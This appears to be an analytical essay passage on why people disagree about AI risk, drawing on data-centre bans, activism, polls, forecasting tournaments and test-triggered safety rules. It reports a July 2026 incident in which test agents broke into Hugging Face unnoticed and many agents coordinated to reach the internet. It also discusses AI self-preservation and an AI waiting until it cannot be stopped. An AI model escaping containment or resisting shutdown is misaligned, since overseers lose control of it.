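The formula p × L − c can show how such reasons combine in one person. Suppose a neighbour of a planned site is 90 per cent sure that she would lose 10 units from noise and 90 per cent sure that she would lose 4 from higher bills. If the ban has a cost of 1, her demand for it is 9 + 3.6 − 1 = 11.6. A man on the other side of the state would never hear the noise. He would also lose 4 units from higher bills, but he thinks a rise is only 20 per cent likely, so his demand is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Of the 11.8-unit gap between them, 9 comes from noise, a difference of interest, and 2.8 comes from their disagreement about bills. On these invented numbers, the neighbour's extra intensity is about three-quarters interest and one-quarter belief.

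A real survey could estimate the shares by asking opponents what would change their minds. If most of them still opposed a project after learning that the developer would pay for all its own power, then bills were not their main reason. Something similar happened in Monterey Park, California, where the developer of a proposed data centre withdrew in March 2026 and residents still voted for a ban in June. An organiser told Governing that the ban would stop future councils from changing their minds, which is a good reason to vote for it if you expect another developer to come along.

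For some voters, data centres stand for AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, describes focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan. Participants called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether the buildings would help companies spy on them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, says the buildings represent people's fear of losing their jobs. Others object for different reasons. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told WOWO that she has no objection to AI in general, but thought developers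 got too many tax breaks and local people too little say.

The mixture matters because a ban works much better against some of these harms than others. If Trenton keeps a data centre out, its residents avoid the noise. But the company can still build in another state or country, and the Cato Institute mentions Google's announced $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A voter who opposed the building because she feared for her job would still be about as exposed to AI as before.

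### Workers, artists and parents

Workers have some of the clearest interests. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118, partly to limit the use of AI. The writers won a rule that studios cannot make them use it. Both unions were also striking over pay, so the length of the strikes doesn't measure how much their members feared AI. Mills reports that younger union members in Michigan told the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo they were worried about the careers they were just starting. An apprentice and a worker about to retire may agree about what AI will be able to do, but the apprentice has more to lose, so their interests differ. Estimates of how much the apprentice would lose, however, depend on forecasts about AI that economists dispute.

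Artists usually argue from interest and principle together. In October 2024 more than 10,000 writers, musicians and actors signed a statement that called the unlicensed use of creative work to train AI an unjust threat to their livelihoods. The threat concerns an interest and, like the apprentice's, depends on a forecast, while the claim of injustice is a moral judgement. A novelist certain that no machine would ever take her readers might still object to a company copying her books without asking, so the claim of injustice would remain even if everyone agreed on the forecast.

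Bereaved parents are harder to classify. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after the death of their 16-year-old son, and in September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate committee. No law they win can now protect their sons, so L in the formula mostly covers other people's children. These parents know more than most people about what such conversations can be like and care more about preventing them, although many families with teenagers at home have a larger stake in future rules. Their claim to be heard rests on what they saw, so their stake is a bad measure of it.

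### Why few people march against extinction

Campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI attract far fewer people. PauseAI, probably the best-known group protesting about it, drew about 300 people to its largest demonstration so far, in London in February 2026. A petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the developer gave up the project.

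That comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march. More than 100,000 people signed an October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it. But the institute could collect signatures from the whole world, while the petition concerned one small town.

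Even someone who feared extinction as much as the resident fears noise would have a weaker selfish reason to march. Suppose a data centre would do 10 units of harm to each of 2,000 residents, and one more person at the council meeting lowers the chance that it goes ahead by one in a thousand. Attending is worth 0.01 units to the resident and 20 to the whole town. Now suppose extinction would do 90 units of harm to each person, and one more marcher lowers its probability by one in a billion. Marching is worth 0.00000009 units to the marcher, less than a hundred-thousandth of what the resident gains by attending, but 720 units to the world's eight billion people together.

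The numbers are invented, but the difference is real and large. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because each member of a small group gets a noticeable share of what the group wins. Opponents of a data centre have this advantage, but humanity as a whole does not. So the 300 people in London probably did not march mainly to save their own lives, even if they feared for them. They had to think the danger was real, care about what happens to other people, and believe, or at least hope, that a march could help.

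For the same reason, protest size is a poor measure of how many people share a fear. People who fear extinction can also change careers, give money or write to politicians. ControlAI, a campaign group with a very small staff, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support its case for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. A few worried people who choose their methods well may have more influence than a large crowd.

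### What the message experiments measure

Campaigners have run experiments to find out which harms move people to act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a trial with 3,467 British adults. The lab randomly assigned them to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Over a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for regulation. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

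The harm that moved people most scored exactly 100, so the index seems to show how each harm did relative to the most effective one. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects raise money, described a design with eight versions of the text. If the trial kept to that number, each version had about 430 readers. When a quarter of such a group signs a petition, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, and two groups must differ by roughly 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gap between 100 and 14 is safer to rely on than the one between 58 and 38.

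*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) had a similar result for existential risk. It tested campaign messages on 1,063 respondents, and those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people, while those about jobs and children had the most. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. Two of them worked for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigners to make more use of everyday harms, and another worked for a campaign consultancy. These ties don't justify dismissing the results, but they are a reason to want other researchers to repeat the tests. Jobs did well here but only moderately in the British trial, so the order of the other harms may depend on the country or on how well each message was written.

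These experiments cannot show that people act only when their own interests are at stake, although some campaigners read the results as proof of it. Random assignment gives each group about the same mix of ages, jobs and neighbourhoods, so the group that reads about extinction has as much to lose from it as the group that reads about the environment. If one text moves people more than another, the cause is the text and its subject, not a difference in the readers' stakes.

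Self-interest would show up as a group responding more strongly to a harm that threatens its own members. Suppose 40 per cent of young illustrators and 25 per cent of retired people signed the petition after reading about job losses, while 25 per cent of each group signed after reading about the environment. The extra 15 points would be good evidence that illustrators were responding to their own stake. Without that comparison, the top score for environmental harm suggests unselfish motives, if anything, since few British adults live near a data centre.

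People may also have had sensible reasons to give extinction a low score. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that nobody can stop the big companies, has little reason to sign anything. How close a risk feels probably matters as well. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about children's safety in the answers during the week when people were using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real people. The danger to a typical respondent's own children had hardly changed that week, but the example was in the news, and Kuran and Sunstein think fears spread through publicised examples.

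The lab warned in its proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting may not produce real campaigns. The size of the London march and the number of data-centre groups are at least consistent with its results. But the trial measured what people do just after reading a page, and most people who devote years to the danger of extinction have read far more than that. A message that has little effect on the average reader may still lead a few people to make that commitment.

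Campaigners don't have to choose between raising fears of catastrophe and raising fears of immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

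Some critics think that fear of AI catastrophe is a product of self-interest. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind American laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave the laws a respectable justification. Bootleggers supported them because they made money selling illegal liquor when the stores were shut.

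The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from new competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and he also counts people paid to warn about AI as bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic. He accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening the public to get rules that would hurt smaller firms.

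Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic backed that law to crush small firms, but other rules the company might support could still harm them. A requirement to spend $50 million on tests before releasing a model would hardly trouble a company with revenue of $50 billion, but it would ruin a new one. Whether a rule helps bootleggers depends on who would pay for it.

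Other critics attribute the interest to a class of people more than to a company. In 2023, responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors argued that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from harms that AI companies already do to workers and to people who face discrimination. On this view, wealthy people find it more comfortable to worry about a machine that might kill everyone than about one that already harms the poor. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against the idea that one worry crowds out the other in readers' minds, but they do not test whether this happens on the agendas of legislators and donors, who have limited time and money.

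A fear may be justified even if a company profits from it. Local votes against data centres are an example. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) advises investors that existing data centres may command higher rents now that new ones are harder to build. Their owners can therefore gain from new bans, much as the bootleggers gained from Sunday closing, but the neighbours' complaints about noise can still be justified.

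A warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it stands to gain. If an executive with nothing to gain would warn the public 90 per cent of the time when AI was dangerous and 30 per cent of the time when it was not, his warning would triple the odds that AI is dangerous. If a warning would also help his business, he might still give one 80 per cent of the time when there was no danger, and it would then multiply the odds by only about 1.1. The same applies to reassurance. Andreessen's firm has invested heavily in AI, so one would expect him to say that AI will save the world whether or not it is dangerous.

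Many people who warn of extinction had no product to protect. Philosophers and computer scientists were writing about the danger before any company made money from large AI models, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about it. How much employees risk by signing letters or resigning varies widely. The charge of self-interest is therefore strongest against companies that ask for particular rules, and it is a weak explanation of why anyone believes in the danger.

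Campaigners on both sides of AI regulation also receive funding. Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation, announced about $100 million of support when it started in August 2025, according to Mills. It is backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which wants stronger rules. Anyone who discounts campaigners because of their funding should discount both sides, and the side that opposes regulation has so far had more money.

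### AI in the 2026 elections

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent subject throughout the United States, and polls gave very different results on how much it mattered. Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, and AI came last with 1 per cent. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes the NBC News exit poll, in which 23 per cent said that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor.

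The two polls measured different things. Cygnal counted only each voter's single choice, so an issue that everybody ranked third would score zero. NBC let voters call as many issues crucial as they liked, and it asked about data centres, which also raise the cost of electricity. A pre-election AP-NORC poll, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), put living costs far ahead of AI. The share of voters who let AI affect their choice is between 1 and 56 per cent, a range too wide to be very informative.

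The election results are also hard to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott first promised that his state would lead AI development, then said it would stop issuing permits for data centres, and he lost. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had also become more sceptical of data centres, and he won. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, gaining a net 262 seats in state legislatures by Bonatesta's count, so many of these candidates might have won without mentioning data centres. Campaigners who credit the issue with particular victories also have an interest in persuading politicians that they are right.

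Politicians did respond, as Hill's theory of elections would predict. Candidates in both parties moved towards people who cared a great deal and were easy to identify. They could also appeal to feelings that went beyond electricity bills. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) quotes an advertisement by Paige Cognetti, a Democratic candidate in Pennsylvania, who reminded voters of big companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up". Her district lies in old coal country, and her message about what had happened to people like them before was closer to group identity. In *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion, a former teacher in Lancashire expressed a similar thought about AI, saying, "It’s for those people up there, it’s not for us."

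Nobody had a chance to vote directly on the danger of extinction. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of American voters said they opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Few of them can have thought about it for long, and different wording might have produced a different answer. But if the figure is roughly right, people who campaign against superintelligence share the majority's opinion and hold it more strongly than most. That would change the intensity problem, because a mild majority and a small, frightened minority would want the same thing, and the intense minority on the other side would be the companies and investors who expect to make a great deal of money by ignoring them.

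## How far the AI risk dispute is about facts

In most of the examples so far, people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who doubt it disagree only about how likely it is. If that is true of real people, evidence could in principle end the dispute. But they may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, whom a delay would hurt and whom they trust to control the technology. Researchers have put much more effort into measuring the disagreement about probability than into measuring these other disagreements.

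### Two attempts at agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. The rules rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had reason to be persuasive as well as accurate. Even so, Karger and colleagues report that by the end the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

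In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed even more. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven worried participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The study therefore shows how two camps argue but can't be used to estimate what experts in general believe.

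In the study later published in an academic journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the median sceptic put in 80 hours of work over eight weeks and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.10 per cent. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent, and many of those who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

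The participants also looked for *cruxes*, the institute's term for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5 per cent.

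That figure understates how useful the crux is. A sceptic whose estimate rose fivefold after a bad test result, from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, would narrow the gap by only 0.4 percentage points. That would still be a large change of mind, and it could matter a good deal if it were enough to make a precaution worthwhile.

The two groups agreed about more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking. The worried group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about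 how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well societies would respond.

The two groups reached these forecasts by different reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group was also readier to rely on arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the worried group had to use such arguments, since anybody who predicts a break with history must explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records was a bad sign.

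None of these differences is about what people want, so the study supports the idea that the dispute is largely about facts. But nobody can look these facts up, and most of them will still be unsettled in 2030.

### What newer surveys measure

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

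*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. Its panel considered the risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI matched or surpassed the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how fast AI will progress, on which new evidence arrives every few months.

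The experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. People with good forecasting records are evidently willing to predict serious accidents with AI, but they doubt that such accidents would lead to the end of the world.

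AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the project invited 19,874 people who had published in leading outlets and analysed 1,580 replies. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the average was 18.3 per cent. About one invited researcher in ten replied, and the project thinks that staff of the leading companies were under-represented.

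Asking people for a number can also make them seem more worried than they are. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers named their main worry in their own words, and only 3 per cent named an existential threat. The two results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent when asked and still worry more about everyday problems.

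The highest and lowest published estimates often concern different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, where a catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The median expert on the institute's panel gave its smaller harm event a 62 per cent chance of happening at all, and the panel gave roughly a one in four chance that, if it did happen, it would happen by 2031. Together these make about a 16 per cent chance by 2031, so the two groups of experts may hardly disagree, even though the first group's estimates sound far more alarming.

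| Who answered, and when | Event | By | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | No date | 10% |
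| Panel experts, mid-2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2050 | 2% |

Individual estimates are harder still to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several that people in the field gave publicly that autumn. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments and companies did nothing to regulate or slow development. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent and gave no date. A risk of 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, while 70 per cent over three years is about 33 per cent a year. Hubinger and Williams therefore seem to disagree widely, but only Williams's estimate assumed that governments and companies would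 do nothing.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) One group saw AI as a tool that people would be able to control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group expected advanced systems to develop drives for control and self-preservation.

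Respondents in the first cluster were less familiar with the ideas behind other researchers' worries, such as *instrumental convergence*, the claim that a system pursuing almost any goal will have reason to protect itself and gather resources. Only 21 per cent of all respondents said they knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

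His own data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risk overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Field asked respondents to read a short passage, which for most was about the dangers of AI or other technology, and their opinions hardly changed. The sceptics in the institute's project were still sceptical after spending 80 hours on the subject.

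The sample was small, and only about one person in ten replied. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship that supported the survey. Still, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, far more than belonged to the worried cluster, so many people who think a disaster unlikely evidently still think it deserves attention.

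### When people agree about the probability

By the formula p × L − c, a precaution is worth its cost to a person when

p > c / L.

If the precaution removes only a share e of the danger, the condition becomes p > c / (e × L). Four people could therefore agree that the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent and still split two to two over the same law if they differ on c, e or L.

| Person | L | c | Share of the danger removed | Threshold | View at 2% |
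|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no special circumstances | 90 | 1 | 100% | 1.1% | Supports |
| A patient waiting for a treatment | 90 | 15 | 100% | 16.7% | Opposes |
| Someone who counts future generations | 9,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.01% | Supports |
| Someone who distrusts the regulator | 90 | 1 | 25% | 4.4% | Opposes |

Some researchers seem to see a serious risk from AI without favouring slower progress. In the AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcomes, but only 34 per cent said slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Another 34 per cent preferred faster progress. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least 17 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more and did not choose a slower pace. Some may have thought that slowing down would do little to reduce the risk,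 and others that the benefits of AI were worth it.

**Acceptable risk.** Some people think some risks are too high to accept, whatever the benefit. Regulators of dangerous industries take a similar approach when they set limits. In guidance from 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, called the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if it was greater than about 1 in 5,000 a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's overall estimate of an AI catastrophe as 0.3 per cent by 2030. Spread over four and a half years, that is about 1 in 1,500 a year, for an event that would kill at least 800 million people.

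Someone who accepts the cautious forecasters' figure and applies an ordinary industrial limit would call the danger intolerable. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". An opponent can fairly reply that AI, unlike a chemical plant, could cure diseases, and that a forecast based on opinion is much less reliable than an engineer's estimate for a plant. This reply is about how to live with uncertainty, so a better forecast would answer only part of it.

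**Future people.** The institute's question about catastrophe does not distinguish a disaster that kills 20 per cent of humanity from one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99 per cent of people and killing all of them is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because only extinction ends the human future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would see the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent as the greater one. People holding these two views could agree on every forecast and still have very different values of L.

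The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives some idea of how many deaths a delay in AI progress might cause. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 500,000 if it progressed rapidly. If a delay postponed that improvement by a year, 1.15 million more people would die, or about 0.014 per cent of the world's eight billion. Someone who counts every living person equally should accept the delay if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.014 percentage points.

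The threshold rises quickly with optimism about AI. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. For someone who expected AI to prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the whole risk at 0.12 per cent, so by their estimate no delay could cut it that much. For the worried group, who put it at 20 per cent, the delay would have to remove about one twenty-seventh of the risk. The forecasts compare fast and slow progress, not a deliberate pause, and many panellists thought that poverty and weak health systems would limit the gains in any case. The size of c is therefore also a factual dispute, and campaigners on both sides discuss it less than p.

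Who loses out is also a question of fairness. The three diseases kill mostly people in poorer countries, who have little say over Californian companies. But the panel also expected rapid progress to raise growth in 2050 to about 5 per cent a year in rich countries, more than double their recent rate, while growth in developing countries would be near 6 per cent with or without it. A Kenyan who agreed with an American about how dangerous AI is might still care more about malaria and less about growth.

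**Trust.** In the table, the person who distrusts the regulator accepts the danger but doubts the remedy. The median expert on the institute's panel thought that, if AI progressed rapidly, there was about a one in four chance that two more democracies among the largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040, which is a reason to take such people seriously. Someone worried about that may not want governments to control the most powerful AI, while someone else may worry more about leaving it to a few companies. In the survey of 272 experts, IDM reports, 23.5 per cent named the concentration of power among their three main concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

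Trust depends partly on facts about institutions, such as whether past regulators did their jobs. A computer scientist who knew exactly how dangerous an AI system was would have no special knowledge of these facts.

### Whether events change minds

Argument has changed people's minds surprisingly little, but events may change them more. In 2022, AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. That date moved up to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024, a period when chatbots improved very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that over nine months the institute's panel also raised its expectations of AI's impact.

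The median estimate of the chance of the worst outcomes in the AI Impacts survey also rose, from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. But people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few respondents change their answers. Each survey also reached a different set of people.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a more direct test. A Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the researchers who were testing them knowing. Other developers soon reported similar incidents, and METR found that hundreds of AI agents had worked together to reach the open internet. The sceptics of 2023 had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would do more than theory to change their minds.

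This was not quite the demonstration they had in mind, because agents that break out of a test have shown that they can get past barriers, but not that they can copy themselves and evade people trying to switch them off. A sceptic could see badly secured software following its instructions too literally, while a worried person could see a small version of what she fears.

If a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent thinks the break-in is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, it should raise his estimate to about 1 per cent. That is just below the 1.1 per cent threshold in the table's first row. A second, unrelated event that is equally strong evidence would raise his estimate to about 9 per cent. So a person may be changing his mind at a reasonable rate for some time before his vote changes.

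Nobody seems to have asked the same people the same question before and after July. The institute's panel gave its forecasts of catastrophe weeks before the incidents became public. The AI Impacts survey came out in September, after the incidents, but its respondents had answered 21 months earlier. The institute's weekly forecasts by AI models began only on 11 September, so there are none from before the break-in. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these forecasts put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5 per cent.

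Public polls have the same gap. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds warned of moderate risk. Concern may have risen between the polls, but "likely" and "moderate risk" are different answers, probably to different questions, and any rise could have come before July.

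The earlier poll is also hard to reconcile with the institute's panel, in which members of the public gave only a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause an event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. Few people can think that AI will probably destroy humanity but probably won't kill 50 people in the next quarter of a century. Many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely probably mean that AI worries them.

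Opinion among researchers may have shifted more. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. At the end of 2024, 34 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress. However, the new survey asked about the most advanced systems, while the AI Impacts survey asked about the pace of AI as a whole. The difference gives reason to suspect that researchers have changed their minds, but we can't estimate by how much until one of the surveys is repeated.

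### Rules that depend on evidence

People who disagree about a danger can sometimes agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. The simplest version is a commitment triggered by a test result. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tests for dangerous abilities would determine what safeguards a model needed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.

The fearful person and the doubter from the first example show why both sides might accept such a rule. Their estimates were 10 and 0.1 per cent, and both had L = 90 and c = 1. Suppose a test will show whether AI can copy itself and resist being shut down, and that a precaution taken afterwards would still work.

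| | Doubter | Fearful person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test finds the ability | 2% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 3% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.04% | 2.5% |
| Value of taking the precaution now | −0.91 | 8 |
| Value of taking it only if the test finds the ability | 0.03 | 7.5 |

The doubter opposes the precaution now but gains slightly from the conditional rule, because he expects it to burden him very little and would want the precaution if the test surprised him. The fearful person gets nearly everything she wants, since she expects the test to find the ability. Neither has to persuade the other beforehand, and an official does not need to weigh how strongly either feels.

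The bargain works only if both sides accept the test. The adversarial collaboration gives some hope of this, because both groups thought tests of dangerous abilities would be informative. But the worried group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the right goals, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technology and power-seeking systems. A single test would therefore leave one side with doubts, so a good rule might need several.

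A test can settle what a system does, but somebody must still decide how much risk people should accept and choose the result that triggers the precaution. That choice again depends on c / L. The patient would want a much more alarming result before accepting a delay than the person who counts future generations would.

Voluntary commitments are also weak because the company that runs the test usually decides what the result means, when a bad result would cost it a great deal of money, and it can rewrite its policy. Outside audits reduce this problem. Auditors can check that a company ran the tests it promised, gave the model a fair chance to show what it could do and reported the results honestly. The July break-in suggests that they could also check whether a company would notice an agent escaping. OpenAI's researchers did not know what their agents were doing, so a commitment to act on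 an escape would have had no effect until somebody noticed. However, an auditor chosen and paid by the company may be reluctant to upset it, a familiar problem in financial accounting.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require operators of offshore platforms to submit one to a regulator after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. A test-based rule lets a company go ahead unless someone finds a danger, while a safety-case rule makes it wait until it has given good reason to think there isn't one. When informed people's estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold, who has the burden of proof can matter more than the test results.

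Offshore engineers could draw on long experience of how platforms fail. No one has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people, so the case that such a system is safe would rest partly on arguments with several steps. The sceptics of 2023 distrusted arguments of this kind when people worried about AI made them.

Governments may also act on evidence without any rule in place. The institute's panel estimated a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the forecasts closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this, because the company had already released them. A law with a trigger would lead to similar arguments about wording, with much more money at stake.

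### Dangers that give no usable warning

Harford likes the idea of learning about large disasters from small ones, since small losses of money or life happen often enough to observe. This works for some kinds of harm. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes will strike a region from the number of small ones, and cyberattacks or power grid failures may also come in many sizes. It would not work for an AI system that waited to act until it could not be stopped, because there would be no smaller attempts to count.

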